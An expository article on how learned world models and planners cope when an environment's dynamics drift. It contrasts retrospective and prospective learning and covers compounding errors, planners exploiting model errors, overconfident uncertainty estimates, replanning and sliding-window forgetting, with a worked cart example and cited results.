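# Retrospective and Prospective Prediction in World Models When the Environment Changes

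## World models in an environment that changes

A world model is a learned model that predicts an environment's next state, and often the reward, from the current state and an action. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes it as an internal predictive model of how an environment evolves and how that evolution depends on what an agent does. Robots and game-playing programs use world models to compare actions before taking any of them.

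Engineers fit a world model to records of past experience. If the environment later starts to respond differently, the model can match those records very well and still be wrong about the period when someone acts on its predictions. Researchers disagree about how to handle this.

People also use the term "world model" more loosely, for video generators, learned simulators and models that produce observations and actions together (Zhu, 2026, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*). The important kind for planning is what Zhu calls an action-conditioned dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. A video predictor that doesn't take actions as input may produce a convincing future, but a planner can't use it to compare the results of different actions.

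### How a planner uses the model

A separate procedure, the planner, chooses the action. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) calls the world model descriptive, because it approximates how states evolve under actions, and the planner normative, because it uses those predictions to pick actions that meet an objective. Separating the two helps in tracing failures. If a robot misses its target, its model of its own motors may be wrong, or the model may be good and the planner's search poor, and the two faults need different fixes.

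Take a cart on a straight track. A command of $u$ units moves it $g \times u$ metres, so $g$ is the distance in metres that the cart travels per unit of command. Its world model fits on one line:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + g\,u_t$$

where $x_t$ is the cart's position at step $t$. Suppose $g$ is 0.80 and the target lies 4 metres ahead. The planner simulates commands of 3, 5 and 7 units, gets moves of 2.4, 4.0 and 5.6 metres, and sends the command of 5.

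Real planners do the same thing with sequences of actions. The planner proposes many candidate sequences, runs each one through the world model step by step, and scores the outcomes, for instance by distance from the goal. The number of simulated steps is the planning horizon. The robot then executes only the first action of the best sequence, observes where it ended up, and plans again. Control engineers call this model predictive control. Zhu explains the replanning as a way to limit prediction errors and disturbances, since each new observation corrects the starting point of the next simulation. The model itself stays the same until somebody refits it.

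The other common method is to train a policy (a direct mapping from situations to actions) inside the model. The model generates simulated experience, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm uses it to improve the policy. The finished policy acts without any search, which saves a great deal of computation when the agent acts. The Dreamer agents work this way. But because the policy is trained only in simulation, it can learn the model's errors about the real environment.

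### Stationarity and the kinds of change

An environment is stationary if its rules stay the same over time. In a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of acting step by step, the rules are a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action, and a reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists stationarity as a standard assumption of the framework and notes that user behaviour, network traffic and weather may break it in real systems. Zhu's introduction also assumes that transition rules stay the same within an environment, though they may differ between environments. According to *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026), researchers typically study world models under this assumption.

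An environment can be stationary even while its state changes. A thrown ball keeps moving, but gravity stays the same throughout its flight, so one fixed rule describes the whole motion. An environment is non-stationary when the rule itself changes, or when the rewards or the distribution of the data change.

The modeller partly chooses what belongs in the state and what belongs in the rule. If a robot's state leaves out the wear on its motors, its dynamics seem to change from month to month. Adding wear to the state may let a single fixed rule cover every month. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that writing down states and actions does not make a decision process correct, because the state has to contain the information needed to predict the future. But the missing quantity may be unknown or impossible to measure.

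An environment can change in several ways, and what a learner can do about a change depends on its form. Gradual drift is slow and continuous, as when a phone battery holds slightly less charge each month. An abrupt change happens at a single moment, called the changepoint, as when a bridge closes and cuts off the old route to work. Cyclic changes, such as rush-hour traffic, repeat on a schedule, so a driver who knows the time can expect them.

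Other conditions return at irregular intervals. A road freezes, thaws, and freezes again some weeks later. A set of conditions that holds for a while and may return is called a regime. Unlike with a cycle, the driver cannot tell from the date alone which regime the road is in, and has to recognise ice from the forecast or from the first skid.

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys agents that adapt by reading their own interaction history, without retraining. It classifies the problem by what changes, how the change unfolds and how much of it the agent can observe. It also separates abrupt switches from gradual drift, and recurring conditions from one-way degradation. In their account, old records mostly lose their value under one-way degradation, but when conditions recur, they can mislead for months and then become useful again, as last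 winter's driving experience does on the first icy morning.

These forms mix. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) observes that earlier work on continual reinforcement learning usually modelled change as a series of separate tasks with abrupt switches between them. It studies a hidden parameter that moves smoothly instead, for instance along a noisy sine wave, so that the dynamics drift and also come back to earlier values. A test in *ε-WM* (2026), a paper on adapting world models to changing dynamics, covers more of the range. On three robot datasets, each episode follows one of six patterns, in equal numbers:

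- no lasting change
- one lasting change
- switches to new values
- alternation between two settings
- changes that return to normal
- slow drift.

All six describe how a change unfolds over time, but not what causes it. The important case here is change that the agent itself causes, and spam filtering is an everyday example. Bai, Acharyya and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimal Control of the Future via Prospective Learning with Control* that early spam filters were designed on the assumption that the world does not change and that the filter's decisions do not affect it. Both assumptions failed on deployment because spammers altered their messages to get past the filter.

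Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, call change passive when it comes from outside causes, active when it comes from the agent's own past actions, and hybrid when it comes from both. They use the example of a robot that does one task a day to show why the cause matters. Walking earns a reward of 8 and running earns 10, but running wears the motors and lowers the next day's returns for both gaits. A method that attributes the decline to outside causes chooses the gait with the higher reward each day, which is always running. This speeds up the damage, although walking would earn more in the long run. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review of the field, describes the hybrid case as the most representative of many real applications, though less common in the research literature.

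### The cart on day 20

The cart can now start to wear out. On day $n$ its response to commands is

$$g_n = 1.00 - 0.01\,n$$

metres per unit, which gives 0.80 on day 20 and 0.60 on day 40. The decline follows the calendar, however hard anybody drives the cart. In Chandak and colleagues' terms it is passive, and it is about the simplest drift there could be.

The operators do not know the formula. Each day they get one measurement of $g$, with random noise whose standard deviation is 0.05, five times the true daily fall of 0.01. They can therefore learn almost nothing about the direction of the change from two successive measurements, because the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.07. The change is easier to detect over a longer period. Between day 1 and day 20, $g$ falls by 0.19 metres per unit, nearly four times the standard deviation of the noise in a single measurement.

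The last data come from day 20. The operators need plans for day 21 and day 40, when the true values will be 0.79 and 0.60. The forecast lead is the time from the last observation to the time a prediction is for, here 1 day and 20 days. Suppose the operators' model has the day-20 value exactly right, and they keep using that value unchanged. It will be off by 0.01 on day 21, which hardly matters, and by 0.20 on day 40.

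### Retrospective and prospective learning

Keeping the value of 0.80 is retrospective learning, and forecasting a lower value for day 40 would be prospective learning. The terms come from De Silva and colleagues, a large group of machine-learning researchers and neuroscientists who have written about them since 2022, at first as the Future Learning Collective. One member, the neuroscientist Konrad Kording, recalls in his blog post *Prospective Learning* that he, Timothy Verstynen and Joshua Vogelstein spent about three years trying to state what they felt was missing from biological and artificial intelligence.

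*Prospective Learning* (2022), the collective's position paper, used "retrospective learning" for learning that assumes the future resembles the past, as when a system sees pictures of objects with their names and then names more pictures of the same objects. Prospective learning was learning for an uncertain future, and it had four ingredients: continual learning, built-in constraints, curiosity and the estimation of causes. This first definition was broad enough to cover much of intelligence in general, so it would be hard to say whether a particular world model qualified.

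The later definition is much narrower and easier to apply. In the version in *Prospective Learning* (De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024), a prospective learner takes the data up to the present and returns a sequence of predictors, one for each future time, aiming for low expected loss on future data. A retrospective learner returns the single predictor that best fits the past data, for use at all later times. *Prospective Learning in Retrospect* (Bai, Shuai and colleagues, 2025) describes this sequence equivalently as one predictor that takes time as an additional input.

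De Silva and colleagues framed their definition for prediction in general, but it also applies to world models, with the world model as the predictor. For the cart, a retrospective learner gives the planner one value of $g$, while a prospective learner gives it a schedule of values, one for day 21, another for day 22 and so on.

A retrospective learner is sometimes the better choice. If the cart were not wearing out, a single value would be right, and a schedule would only add the risk of mistaking noise for a trend. Regular refitting is useful, but it does not make a learner prospective. Operators who refit their model every evening still have, on the evening of day 20, only one value to use for both day 21 and day 40.

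### Predicting far ahead with a fixed rule

One could object that every world model is already prospective, because it predicts future states.

The objection conflates the predicted states with the rule that produces them. Suppose the planner simulates ten commands of one unit each, with $g$ at 0.80. The model predicts positions of 0.8 metres, 1.6 metres and so on up to 8.0 metres. These ten predictions about the future all depend on one number estimated from past data. Zhu's formulation of the planning problem likewise uses the same learned transition model for every simulated step, so the state changes during the simulation but the dynamics remain those learned from the training data.

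Some researchers train world models for accuracy many steps ahead, because small errors accumulate when a model runs on its own predictions. This can make a model much better, but it does not make it prospective in De Silva and colleagues' sense. A cart model that predicts a hundred commands ahead without error on day 20 has an excellent estimate of $g$ for day 20, but its operators would be using that same estimate to plan for day 40.

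Models with a memory are harder to classify. Zhu points out that past transitions help an agent to identify the dynamics of an unfamiliar environment, and a model that uses the recent history can detect that the cart has become sluggish without any retraining. If it keeps today's sluggishness constant throughout the simulation, it has adapted to the present but still treats the rule as fixed from now on. A prospective model also predicts how the rule will change, so the rule in its simulation can differ from one future time to another. In this example, it would learn how the sluggishness grows and apply that growth to the days ahead.

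### Four views and two questions

There are four main views of what the cart's operators, and builders of world models generally, should do.

1. Keep the model recent: fit it to the latest data, discard what has gone stale, and refit often enough that the model never falls far behind.
2. Learn how the environment changes, for instance that $g$ falls by about 0.01 a day, and extrapolate to the day on which the plan will run.
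3. Treat the change as a hidden state, such as the condition of the motor, and infer it from the cart's recent behaviour.
4. Plan for a range of possible futures, and choose commands that give acceptable results whether $g$ on day 40 turns out to be 0.75 or 0.50.

The views overlap, and a working system may combine several of them. They disagree on two questions. The first is whether real change is regular enough to extrapolate. Chandak and colleagues assume what they call higher-order stationarity, meaning that things change but the way they change stays fixed. The cart satisfies this assumption by construction, since it loses the same amount every day. Chandak and colleagues also concede that an informative prediction of future performance may be impossible if the changes are arbitrary. The second question is whether anticipating a change improves decisions, since an operator who measures,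 refits and plans again every day may lose very little by reacting one day late.

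## How an outdated model produces bad plans

On the evening of day 20, the cart's operators fit their model and estimate $g$ at 0.81 metres per unit. This is slightly above the true 0.80 because their measurements come from several days during which $g$ was falling. They do not refit the model before day 40, when the true value is 0.60 and they ask the planner for a trip of 10 metres.

The planner divides 10 by 0.81 and sends a command of 12.35 units, which the model predicts will stop the cart exactly on the target. The cart actually travels 0.60 × 12.35 = 7.41 metres and stops 2.59 metres short. The planner's search worked correctly, since 12.35 is the best command according to the model. The right command was 16.67, which the planner rejected because the model predicts it would overshoot by 3.5 metres.

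This plan has one step and depends on one number. Robots plan over many steps and compare hundreds of candidate plans, and both can make the damage worse.

### Errors that add up over simulated steps

Most world models predict one step at a time and use each prediction as the starting point for the next. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) points out that a model can therefore be accurate at every step and still fail over a long simulation, and that known remedies reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

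How fast the error grows depends on the environment. Li, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Myopic World Models*, derive the usual bound. Suppose the model is wrong by at most $\epsilon$ in one step, and the real dynamics enlarge a difference between two states by at most a factor $L$ per step. The error after $K$ steps is then at most

$$\epsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{K-1}).$$

For the cart, $L$ is 1, because a cart that starts 10 centimetres too far back also ends 10 centimetres too far back. The bound is then $K\epsilon$. On day 40, the model predicts that ten commands of one unit each will move the cart 8.1 metres, but it moves only 6.0. The error of 0.21 metres per command adds up to 2.1 metres.

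Errors grow faster for a walking robot, because a slight lean soon turns into a larger one. If $L$ is 1.1, the bound after 50 steps is about 1,164 times $\epsilon$, compared with 50 times $\epsilon$ for the cart. If $L$ is below 1, differences shrink at each step, and the total error stays limited however long the simulation runs.

The bound assumes the worst case, in which all the errors are in the same direction. Random errors partly cancel, so ten independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.21 metres would typically add up to about 0.66 metres. But wear makes every move of the cart too short, so the errors add up to the full 2.1 metres. An outdated model can easily come closer to the worst case than a model whose errors are only noise.

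### Training for long horizons

Li and colleagues try to avoid this accumulation. Their Direct Prediction World Model (DPWM) takes the first observation and the whole sequence of actions, and predicts only the final observation. It does this in a single pass, so it never uses its own predictions as input. Training sequences have up to 100 actions.

They tested it on simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of control tasks, and compared it with two other models. ADM had trained on sequences of at most three steps, and MoSim, which has some physics built in, predicts one step at a time. The mean squared errors of the final prediction on the humanoid walking task were as follows.

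| Steps ahead | DPWM | ADM | MoSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 1.90 | 28.52 | 9.25 |
| 100 | 5.78 | 49.46 | 17.49 |
| 200 | 7.78 | 51.05 | 20.43 |

The network's design explains only a little of this. When Li and colleagues retrained ADM on sequences of up to 100 steps, its error at 100 steps fell from 0.78 to 0.30 on a normalised scale, close to DPWM's 0.27, but its error at one step rose from 0.14 to 0.34. They measured only prediction accuracy, so it is still unclear how much better a robot would act with such a model.

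*Back on Track* (2026), a paper on correcting a robot's policy during deployment, uses a milder version of the idea. It trains the model on single steps first, then gradually lengthens the simulated sequences to 16 steps so that the model learns to handle its own errors.

Long-horizon training reduces the error from chaining predictions, but it can't correct for data that describe an earlier environment. A model trained on complete ten-command trips recorded up to day 20 would still predict about 8.1 metres for day 40, when the cart travels only 6.0.

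In their one test under unfamiliar conditions, Li and colleagues trained on data from a skilled controller and evaluated on random actions. DPWM's error at 100 steps was 0.61, and the short-trained ADM's was 0.80. But the humanoid's body and the physics were the same as in training, so the test doesn't measure how the model would do with a worn motor.

### How planners find a model's mistakes

A planner keeps the candidate plans with the best predicted outcomes. Some of these are good, and others only look good because the model overrates them. Researchers call choosing an overrated plan "model exploitation." A navigation program with last year's map will keep sending drivers over a bridge that has since closed, because the map still shows it as the shortest route. If the city has also opened a faster road, the program will never suggest it.

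*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition. Write $J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi)$ for the expected return, or total reward, of a policy $\pi$ under the transition model $\mathcal{T}$. Two transition models $\mathcal{T}$ and $\mathcal{T}'$ are exploitable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders:

$$J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi) > J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\mathcal{T}'}(\pi') > J_{\mathcal{T}'}(\pi).$$

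The definition applies to any two sets of dynamics, including those of the same cart on two different days. The commands 12.35 and 16.67 fit the definition because the operators' model ranks 12.35 higher, but the real cart on day 40 does better with 16.67.

The paper proves that such reversals are almost unavoidable when the planner can choose from a continuous range of policies. The exceptions are models that rank all policies in the same order and models under which every policy is equally good. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions. A reversal may also be too small to matter.

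A second result in the paper is more useful in practice, because it limits how large the reversals can be. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the two models' next-state probabilities (their total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1), and let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1. If the designer tolerates reversals worth up to one unit of reward, planning is safe up to an effective horizon of

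$$H = 1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\delta}}$$

steps. With $\delta = 0.01$ this gives 11 steps, and with $\delta = 0.04$ only 6. As an environment drifts away from its model, $\delta$ grows and the guarantee covers shorter and shorter plans. Longer plans may still turn out well, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) observed exploitation during a search. Their planner sampled 300 action sequences, kept the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, sampled new ones around those, and repeated this for 30 rounds. They also executed the current plan after every round. In one task, where an agent had to get through a door between two rooms, further search lowered the predicted cost but made the plans worse. They succeeded in 56% of cases after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60.

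Tian and colleagues traced the fault to the training data. In the recorded images the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but in the stored positions it moved only one. The trained model therefore predicted half the true movement for each action, so the planner chose actions that were too large. After they fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, 82% of the final plans succeeded. The environment never changed in this experiment, so the result is not direct evidence about drift. But like the cart's model, this model had a wrong estimate of how strongly the agent responds to commands.

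In seven of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner they tested, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier round had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares the return that a model predicts for each plan with the return the agent then receives. The predictions were too high by 2.05 to 2.19 for plans of 10 steps and by 2.41 to 2.56 for plans of 30 steps, so tripling the horizon increased the error only modestly. The paper attributes the overestimates to a value estimate that its training method pushes upwards. It found no evidence that a planner using gradients exploited the model's errors more than random sampling did, though one might expect gradients to steer the planner towards them.

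Ordinary accuracy checks can miss the problem. The faulty model in Tian and colleagues' experiment had a normal error on its validation data. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) found the same weakness in learned reward models. One was correct on 88% of held-out examples, but its ranking of the planner's own proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true ranking.

One partial remedy is to keep the search close to familiar actions. *Back on Track* samples candidates around the action the robot's usual policy would take, which reduces exploitation without eliminating it. This approach helps less against drift, because the effects of familiar actions may be what has changed. The cart's command of 12.35 units, for example, is an ordinary action. Planning against the worst case is a different kind of protection and belongs to the fourth view.

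### Policies trained on old experience

Agents like Dreamer don't search when they act, but old data still affect them because they train in simulations produced by the world model. Suppose the replay buffer, the store of past experience used to train the world model, holds 100,000 steps and the environment changed 1,000 steps ago. Then 99% of the model's training data describe the old environment, and the policy trains mostly for conditions that no longer exist.

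*Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers robots with a damaged actuator or a new payload. Outdated records in the replay buffer can slow the model's adaptation, but emptying the buffer may discard records that are still useful.

A policy also takes longer to correct than a planner. A policy trained in the cart's day-20 model learns to divide the remaining distance by 0.81. If the operators refit the model on day 40 and get 0.60, a planner uses the new value on the next trip, but the policy keeps dividing by 0.81 until someone retrains it in the new model.

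### When a model is confident and wrong

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (Iten, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows why operators can't count on an outdated model to give a high uncertainty estimate. Such an estimate would let them know to distrust the model's plans or take new measurements first.

The analysis uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a best estimate $\mu$ for every situation and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for the uncertainty of that estimate. The uncertainty is small where there are many measurements of similar situations, which is reasonable if the function behind the measurements stays fixed. If the function changes, the old measurements bias $\mu$ towards outdated values but still reduce $\sigma$. The formula for $\sigma$ includes the measured situations and the noise level but not the results, so contradictory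 measurements don't raise $\sigma$.

The same thing happens with a simple average. Suppose the operators average all twenty daily measurements of $g$, each with a noise of 0.05. The standard error is $0.05/\sqrt{20}$, or about 0.011, whether or not the cart has worn. The average comes out near 0.895, but the true value on day 21 is 0.79, more than nine standard errors lower.

Iten and colleagues add the missing part. They divide time into episodes and assume that the dynamics can change between episodes but not during one. Let $f_n$ be the true dynamics in the coming episode $n$, and suppose the model uses the data from episodes $m$ to $n-1$. With high probability, for every situation $z$ (a state together with an action),

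$$|f_n(z) - \mu(z)| \;\le\; \beta\,\sigma(z) \;+\; \xi \sum_{s=m}^{n-1} \lVert f_{s+1} - f_s \rVert .$$

The formula applies to each component of the state separately. The first term is the model's uncertainty estimate multiplied by a confidence factor $\beta$. The second term adds up how much the dynamics changed between consecutive episodes since the model's oldest data were collected, and the factor $\xi$ grows with the number of episodes kept. More data usually shrink the first term, but they enlarge the second if the environment is drifting.

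The sum includes every change, even those that later cancel out. If a road freezes and then thaws, both changes add to the bound, although the records from before the frost are correct again.

The next step is from wrong predictions to wrong plans. Let $J(\pi, f_n)$ be the return that a policy $\pi$ really earns over an episode of $T$ steps, and $J(\pi, \mu)$ the return that the model predicts. In slightly simplified notation, Iten and colleagues prove that

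$$|J(\pi, f_n) - J(\pi, \mu)| \;\le\; \frac{R_{\max} T}{\sigma_w}\,\beta\,U(\pi) \;+\; \frac{R_{\max} T^2}{\sigma_w}\,\xi \sum_{s=m}^{n-1} \lVert f_{s+1} - f_s \rVert ,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in one step, $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation of the random noise in the real system, and $U(\pi)$ is the model's reported uncertainty added up over the $T$ steps.

The drift term grows with the square of the planning horizon $T$. The proof compares the model with the real dynamics one step at a time. An error can occur at any of the $T$ steps, and each error can affect the rewards of up to $T$ later steps. Doubling the horizon from 10 steps to 20 therefore multiplies the drift term by four.

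The drift term is also the same for every policy. A cautious planner can lower $U(\pi)$ by staying in situations that the model's training data covers well, but this doesn't reduce the drift term.

Both results are upper bounds, and the real error may be far smaller. The gap in return cannot exceed $R_{\max}T$, for instance, so a bound above that value gives no information.

They also apply only to the next episode, whereas the cart's operators are planning on day 20 for day 40. Iten and colleagues don't treat this case, but we can reasonably infer that each further day adds drift that nobody has observed yet. Discarding old data, as they propose, shortens the sum over the past but doesn't address changes after the last observation.

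### What replanning can repair

So far the cart has made one move and stopped 2.59 metres short. Suppose the operators now measure its position after each move and run the planner again, still with the outdated value of 0.81.

| Move | Distance left before (m) | Command (units) | Distance travelled (m) | Distance left after (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 12.35 | 7.41 | 2.59 |
| 2 | 2.59 | 3.20 | 1.92 | 0.67 |
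| 3 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

The cart ends up 17 centimetres from the target, although the model is as wrong on the third move as on the first. Each move covers about 74% of the predicted distance, so the remaining distance shrinks to about 26% of what it was. If $\hat g$ is the model's value and $g$ the true one, each move multiplies the remaining distance by $1 - g/\hat g$.

Replanning therefore brings the cart to its target as long as $g$ is positive and less than twice $\hat g$. If the cart responded more than twice as strongly as the model predicts, each correction would overshoot by more than the last. If the motor were wired in reverse, $g$ would be negative and each correction would move the cart further from the target.

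Tian and colleagues' results also show that replanning can help a lot. On the door task, with searches of only 10 rounds, the first plan solved 54% of the problems, and a second plan from wherever the agent had ended up raised this to 88%. The gain was smaller when a robot arm had to move a cube, where a single plan succeeded in 64% of cases and the benchmark's own procedure, which allows two plans, reached 70%. *Goodhart in the Planner* describes how replanning can go wrong. With some learned rewards, the robot kept following plans that looked good when it made them but no longer looked good when it planned again.

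An outdated model may do little harm if its errors don't change which plan comes out best. In *Plans Are Not Executions*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested planners for self-driving cars in simulation. They kept the planner and its world model unchanged but varied the controller that turns a planned path into steering and acceleration. The planner's driving score averaged 87.98 out of 100 over ten unfamiliar controllers, compared with 88.2 in the standard setting, so the mismatch seems to have lowered the score very little on average.

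Zhao and colleagues then added a component that adjusts the model's predictions to the controller, and the score rose to 88.59. But the component also raised the score by about 0.6 points in the standard setting, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to fixing the mismatch. The gain was larger in scenes where the original planner had scored below 80, from 32.0 to 46.1. Some of that is probably a selection effect, since any other planner would tend to do better on scenes chosen because the original did badly.

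Feedback can't help when the error is irreversible. If a car's brakes have weakened in the same proportion as the cart's motor, from 0.81 to 0.60, the model predicts that full braking will stop the car in 40 metres when the car actually needs 54. A planner that starts braking fully 45 metres from a wall will soon observe that the car is slowing too little, but it can't brake any harder.

Delays can also lead to bad plans. If the cart's position readings arrive one move late and the planner ignores the delay, it sends 12.35 units twice, and the cart ends 4.81 metres past the target. Sometimes the consequences of an action are delayed. In Chandak and colleagues' example, a robot wears out its motors by running. Its measurements look excellent that day, and the loss appears only on the following day.

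Finally, somebody has to observe the error. If the cart has no position sensor and the operators calculate its position from the commands they have sent, the result after the first move will be exactly 10 metres. They will conclude that the cart has arrived and have no reason to plan again.

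## First view: fit the model to recent data only

The simplest way to deal with an outdated model is to refit it on recent data and discard the older data. A baker does this when she orders flour based on the last two weeks' sales. She doesn't need to know why customers are buying less bread, and if sales recover, her orders will catch up within two weeks.

A model fitted to this week's measurements includes the effect of any motor wear, battery ageing or loss of tyre pressure, so the cart's operators don't need to know which of these is happening or whether the change is steady, sudden or irregular. They only have to assume that the cart won't change much between the measurements and the next trip. If the wear stops on day 21, a forecast of further decline will be wrong, but a model that relies on recent measurements will be right again within days.

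### Windows, discounting and resets

A sliding window keeps only the last $w$ observations. *On the Inter-relationships among Drift rate, Forgetting rate, Bias/variance profile and Error* (2018) describes it as a queue that adds each new observation at the back and drops the oldest once it holds more than $w$. With a three-day window, the operators average the measurements from days 18, 19 and 20 on the evening of day 20. The next evening they add day 21 and drop day 18.

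Discounting reduces the weight of an observation as it ages. Before adding each new observation, the learner multiplies the weights of all earlier observations by a fixed factor below 1. If the factor is one half, yesterday's measurement counts half as much as today's, and the one before that a quarter as much. The learner doesn't have to keep the old measurements, since the new estimate is half the old estimate plus half of today's measurement.

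A periodic reset deletes all the data at fixed intervals. The model is least reliable just after each reset, when it has the least data. Wei and Srivastava (2021) point out in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* that losses accumulate quickly around resets.

These methods all discard data on a schedule. Changepoint detection, which comes later in this section, discards data only after a test indicates that something has changed.

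### How long the window should be

Suppose the operators average the last $w$ measurements and use the result $h$ days after the final measurement, where $h$ is the forecast lead. Their estimate has two sources of error.

The first is lag. On the last day of measurement, the data are on average $(w-1)/2$ days old, and the trip is $h$ days later. The estimate therefore describes the cart as it was $h + (w-1)/2$ days before the trip. If $g$ falls by $d$ a day, the estimate is too high by $d\,(h + (w-1)/2)$.

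The second is noise. Averaging $w$ independent measurements, each with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, leaves a variance of $\sigma^2/w$. The expected squared error is the square of the lag error plus this variance:

$$E = d^2\left(h + \frac{w-1}{2}\right)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{w}.$$

The results below use $d = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 0.05$. The typical error is the square root of the expected squared error.

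| Window (days) | Squared error, day 21 | Typical error, day 21 | Typical error, day 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0026 | 0.051 | 0.206 |
| 3 | 0.0012 | 0.035 | 0.212 |
| 10 | 0.0033 | 0.057 | 0.246 |
| 20 | 0.0112 | 0.106 | 0.295 |

For day 21, a three-day window is best. A single measurement is too noisy, and a ten-day window includes measurements that are too old. On day 20, a three-day window gives 0.81 on average, which is the value the operators used for their 10-metre trip.

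For day 40, the typical error is about 0.21 or more with every window, because the cart loses another 0.20 after the last measurement. Someone who favours recent data would reply that the operators should keep measuring. If they measure until day 39, they are again predicting one day ahead, and the typical error is 0.035. This works for a robot that can refit its model every day, but it doesn't help an operator who has to decide on day 20 how large a battery to order for a job on day 40. Later sections discuss whether a fitted trend would do better in such cases.

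Discounting does no better than a window on this cart. If the weights halve every day, the data have an average age of one day and the noise variance is $\sigma^2/3$, the same as with the three-day window. Three days after a sudden change, however, the window contains no old data, while the discounted estimate still gives the old data one eighth of the total weight. Resets do slightly worse on this cart. With a reset every five days, the window grows from one day to five and starts again, and the squared error for the next day averages 0.0016.

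The best window also depends on how fast the cart is changing. For a lead of one day, the formula has its minimum where

$$w^2(w+1) = \frac{2\sigma^2}{d^2},$$

which gives about 3.4 days for this cart and about 17 days for a cart that wears ten times more slowly. So the operators can ignore the form of the change, but they need some idea of its size.

Learners can sometimes balance drift against noise without knowing the size of the drift in advance. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) gives an algorithm that does this. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) applies a similar idea to classification and linear regression, and its algorithm has almost the same error as one given the size of the drift. Both results are about estimating present conditions, so they don't reduce the error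 in predictions for a day three weeks ahead.

### A limit on the total change

The assumption that an environment doesn't change too much has a precise form, called a variation budget. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, use it for a gambler who chooses among $K$ slot machines for $T$ rounds. Let $\mu_t^k$ be the average payout of machine $k$ in round $t$. Besbes and colleagues take the largest change in any machine's average payout from each round to the next, and require that these changes add up to at most $V_T$:

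$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \max_k \left|\mu_{t+1}^k - \mu_t^k\right| \le V_T.$$

The budget limits the total amount of change but not when it happens. For the cart, sixty daily losses of 0.01 use as much of the budget as a single loss of 0.60.

Dynamic regret measures the gambler's success by the total reward lost compared with choosing the best machine in every round. Suppose machine A pays 1 per round for the first 50 rounds and nothing for the next 50, while machine B does the reverse. A gambler who always plays A earns 50, the most that playing a single machine can earn. Switching to B after round 50 would have earned 100, so the dynamic regret is 50.

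Besbes and colleagues prove that no policy can guarantee a dynamic regret below

$$C\,(K V_T)^{1/3}\, T^{2/3},$$

where $C$ is a constant. If the budget stays fixed while the game gets longer, this limit on the loss per round shrinks towards zero, halving each time the game becomes eight times as long. If the budget grows in proportion to $T$, as it does under steady wear, the limit doesn't shrink at all.

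The proof gives the first view its best theoretical support. It divides time into blocks, and in each block one machine, chosen at random, pays slightly more than the others. The earlier blocks contain no information about which machine will be best next, so a gambler gains nothing by trying to forecast it. Wei and Srivastava show that periodic resets and sliding windows achieve regret of the same order as the proof's lower bound on regret, and that discounting comes close. If we know only a limit on total change, forgetting old data does about as well as any method can in the worst case. The cart is a much easier case because its past decline contains information about the next day's decline.

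For $K$ machines, $T$ rounds and a budget of $V_T$, Wei and Srivastava set the reset period at $K^{1/3}(T/V_T)^{2/3}$ rounds, rounded up. With two machines and 1,000 rounds, the gambler should start afresh every 126 rounds if the budget is 1, and every 32 rounds if it is 8.

The gambler must know the budget to use this formula. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (2021) removes that requirement with an algorithm, MASTER, which wraps around an ordinary learning algorithm and restarts it when its tests indicate a change. In theory, MASTER achieves the best possible order of dynamic regret. But *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (Gerogiannis, 2024) proves that the tests don't trigger over any practical length of time, so MASTER behaves much like an algorithm that restarts at random. MASTER's regret bound also exceeds the largest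 possible regret until the number of rounds becomes unreasonably large. In simulations with payouts that changed in steps, methods that used changepoint tests to decide when to restart consistently did better than MASTER.

Slot machines are also simpler than robots because a gambler's choice doesn't affect the next round's situation. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, show that an ordinary sliding window can fail when actions affect later states. A window of $W$ steps may mix data from periods with different dynamics. In the resulting model, getting from one state to another can appear to take about $W$ steps, although it takes far fewer in every real period. They correct this by considering a wider range of models than the data alone would suggest and planning with the most favourable one. They also provide a version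 that tunes itself without knowing the budget. Their results apply to environments with finitely many states and actions.

### Forgetting in a model of a robot

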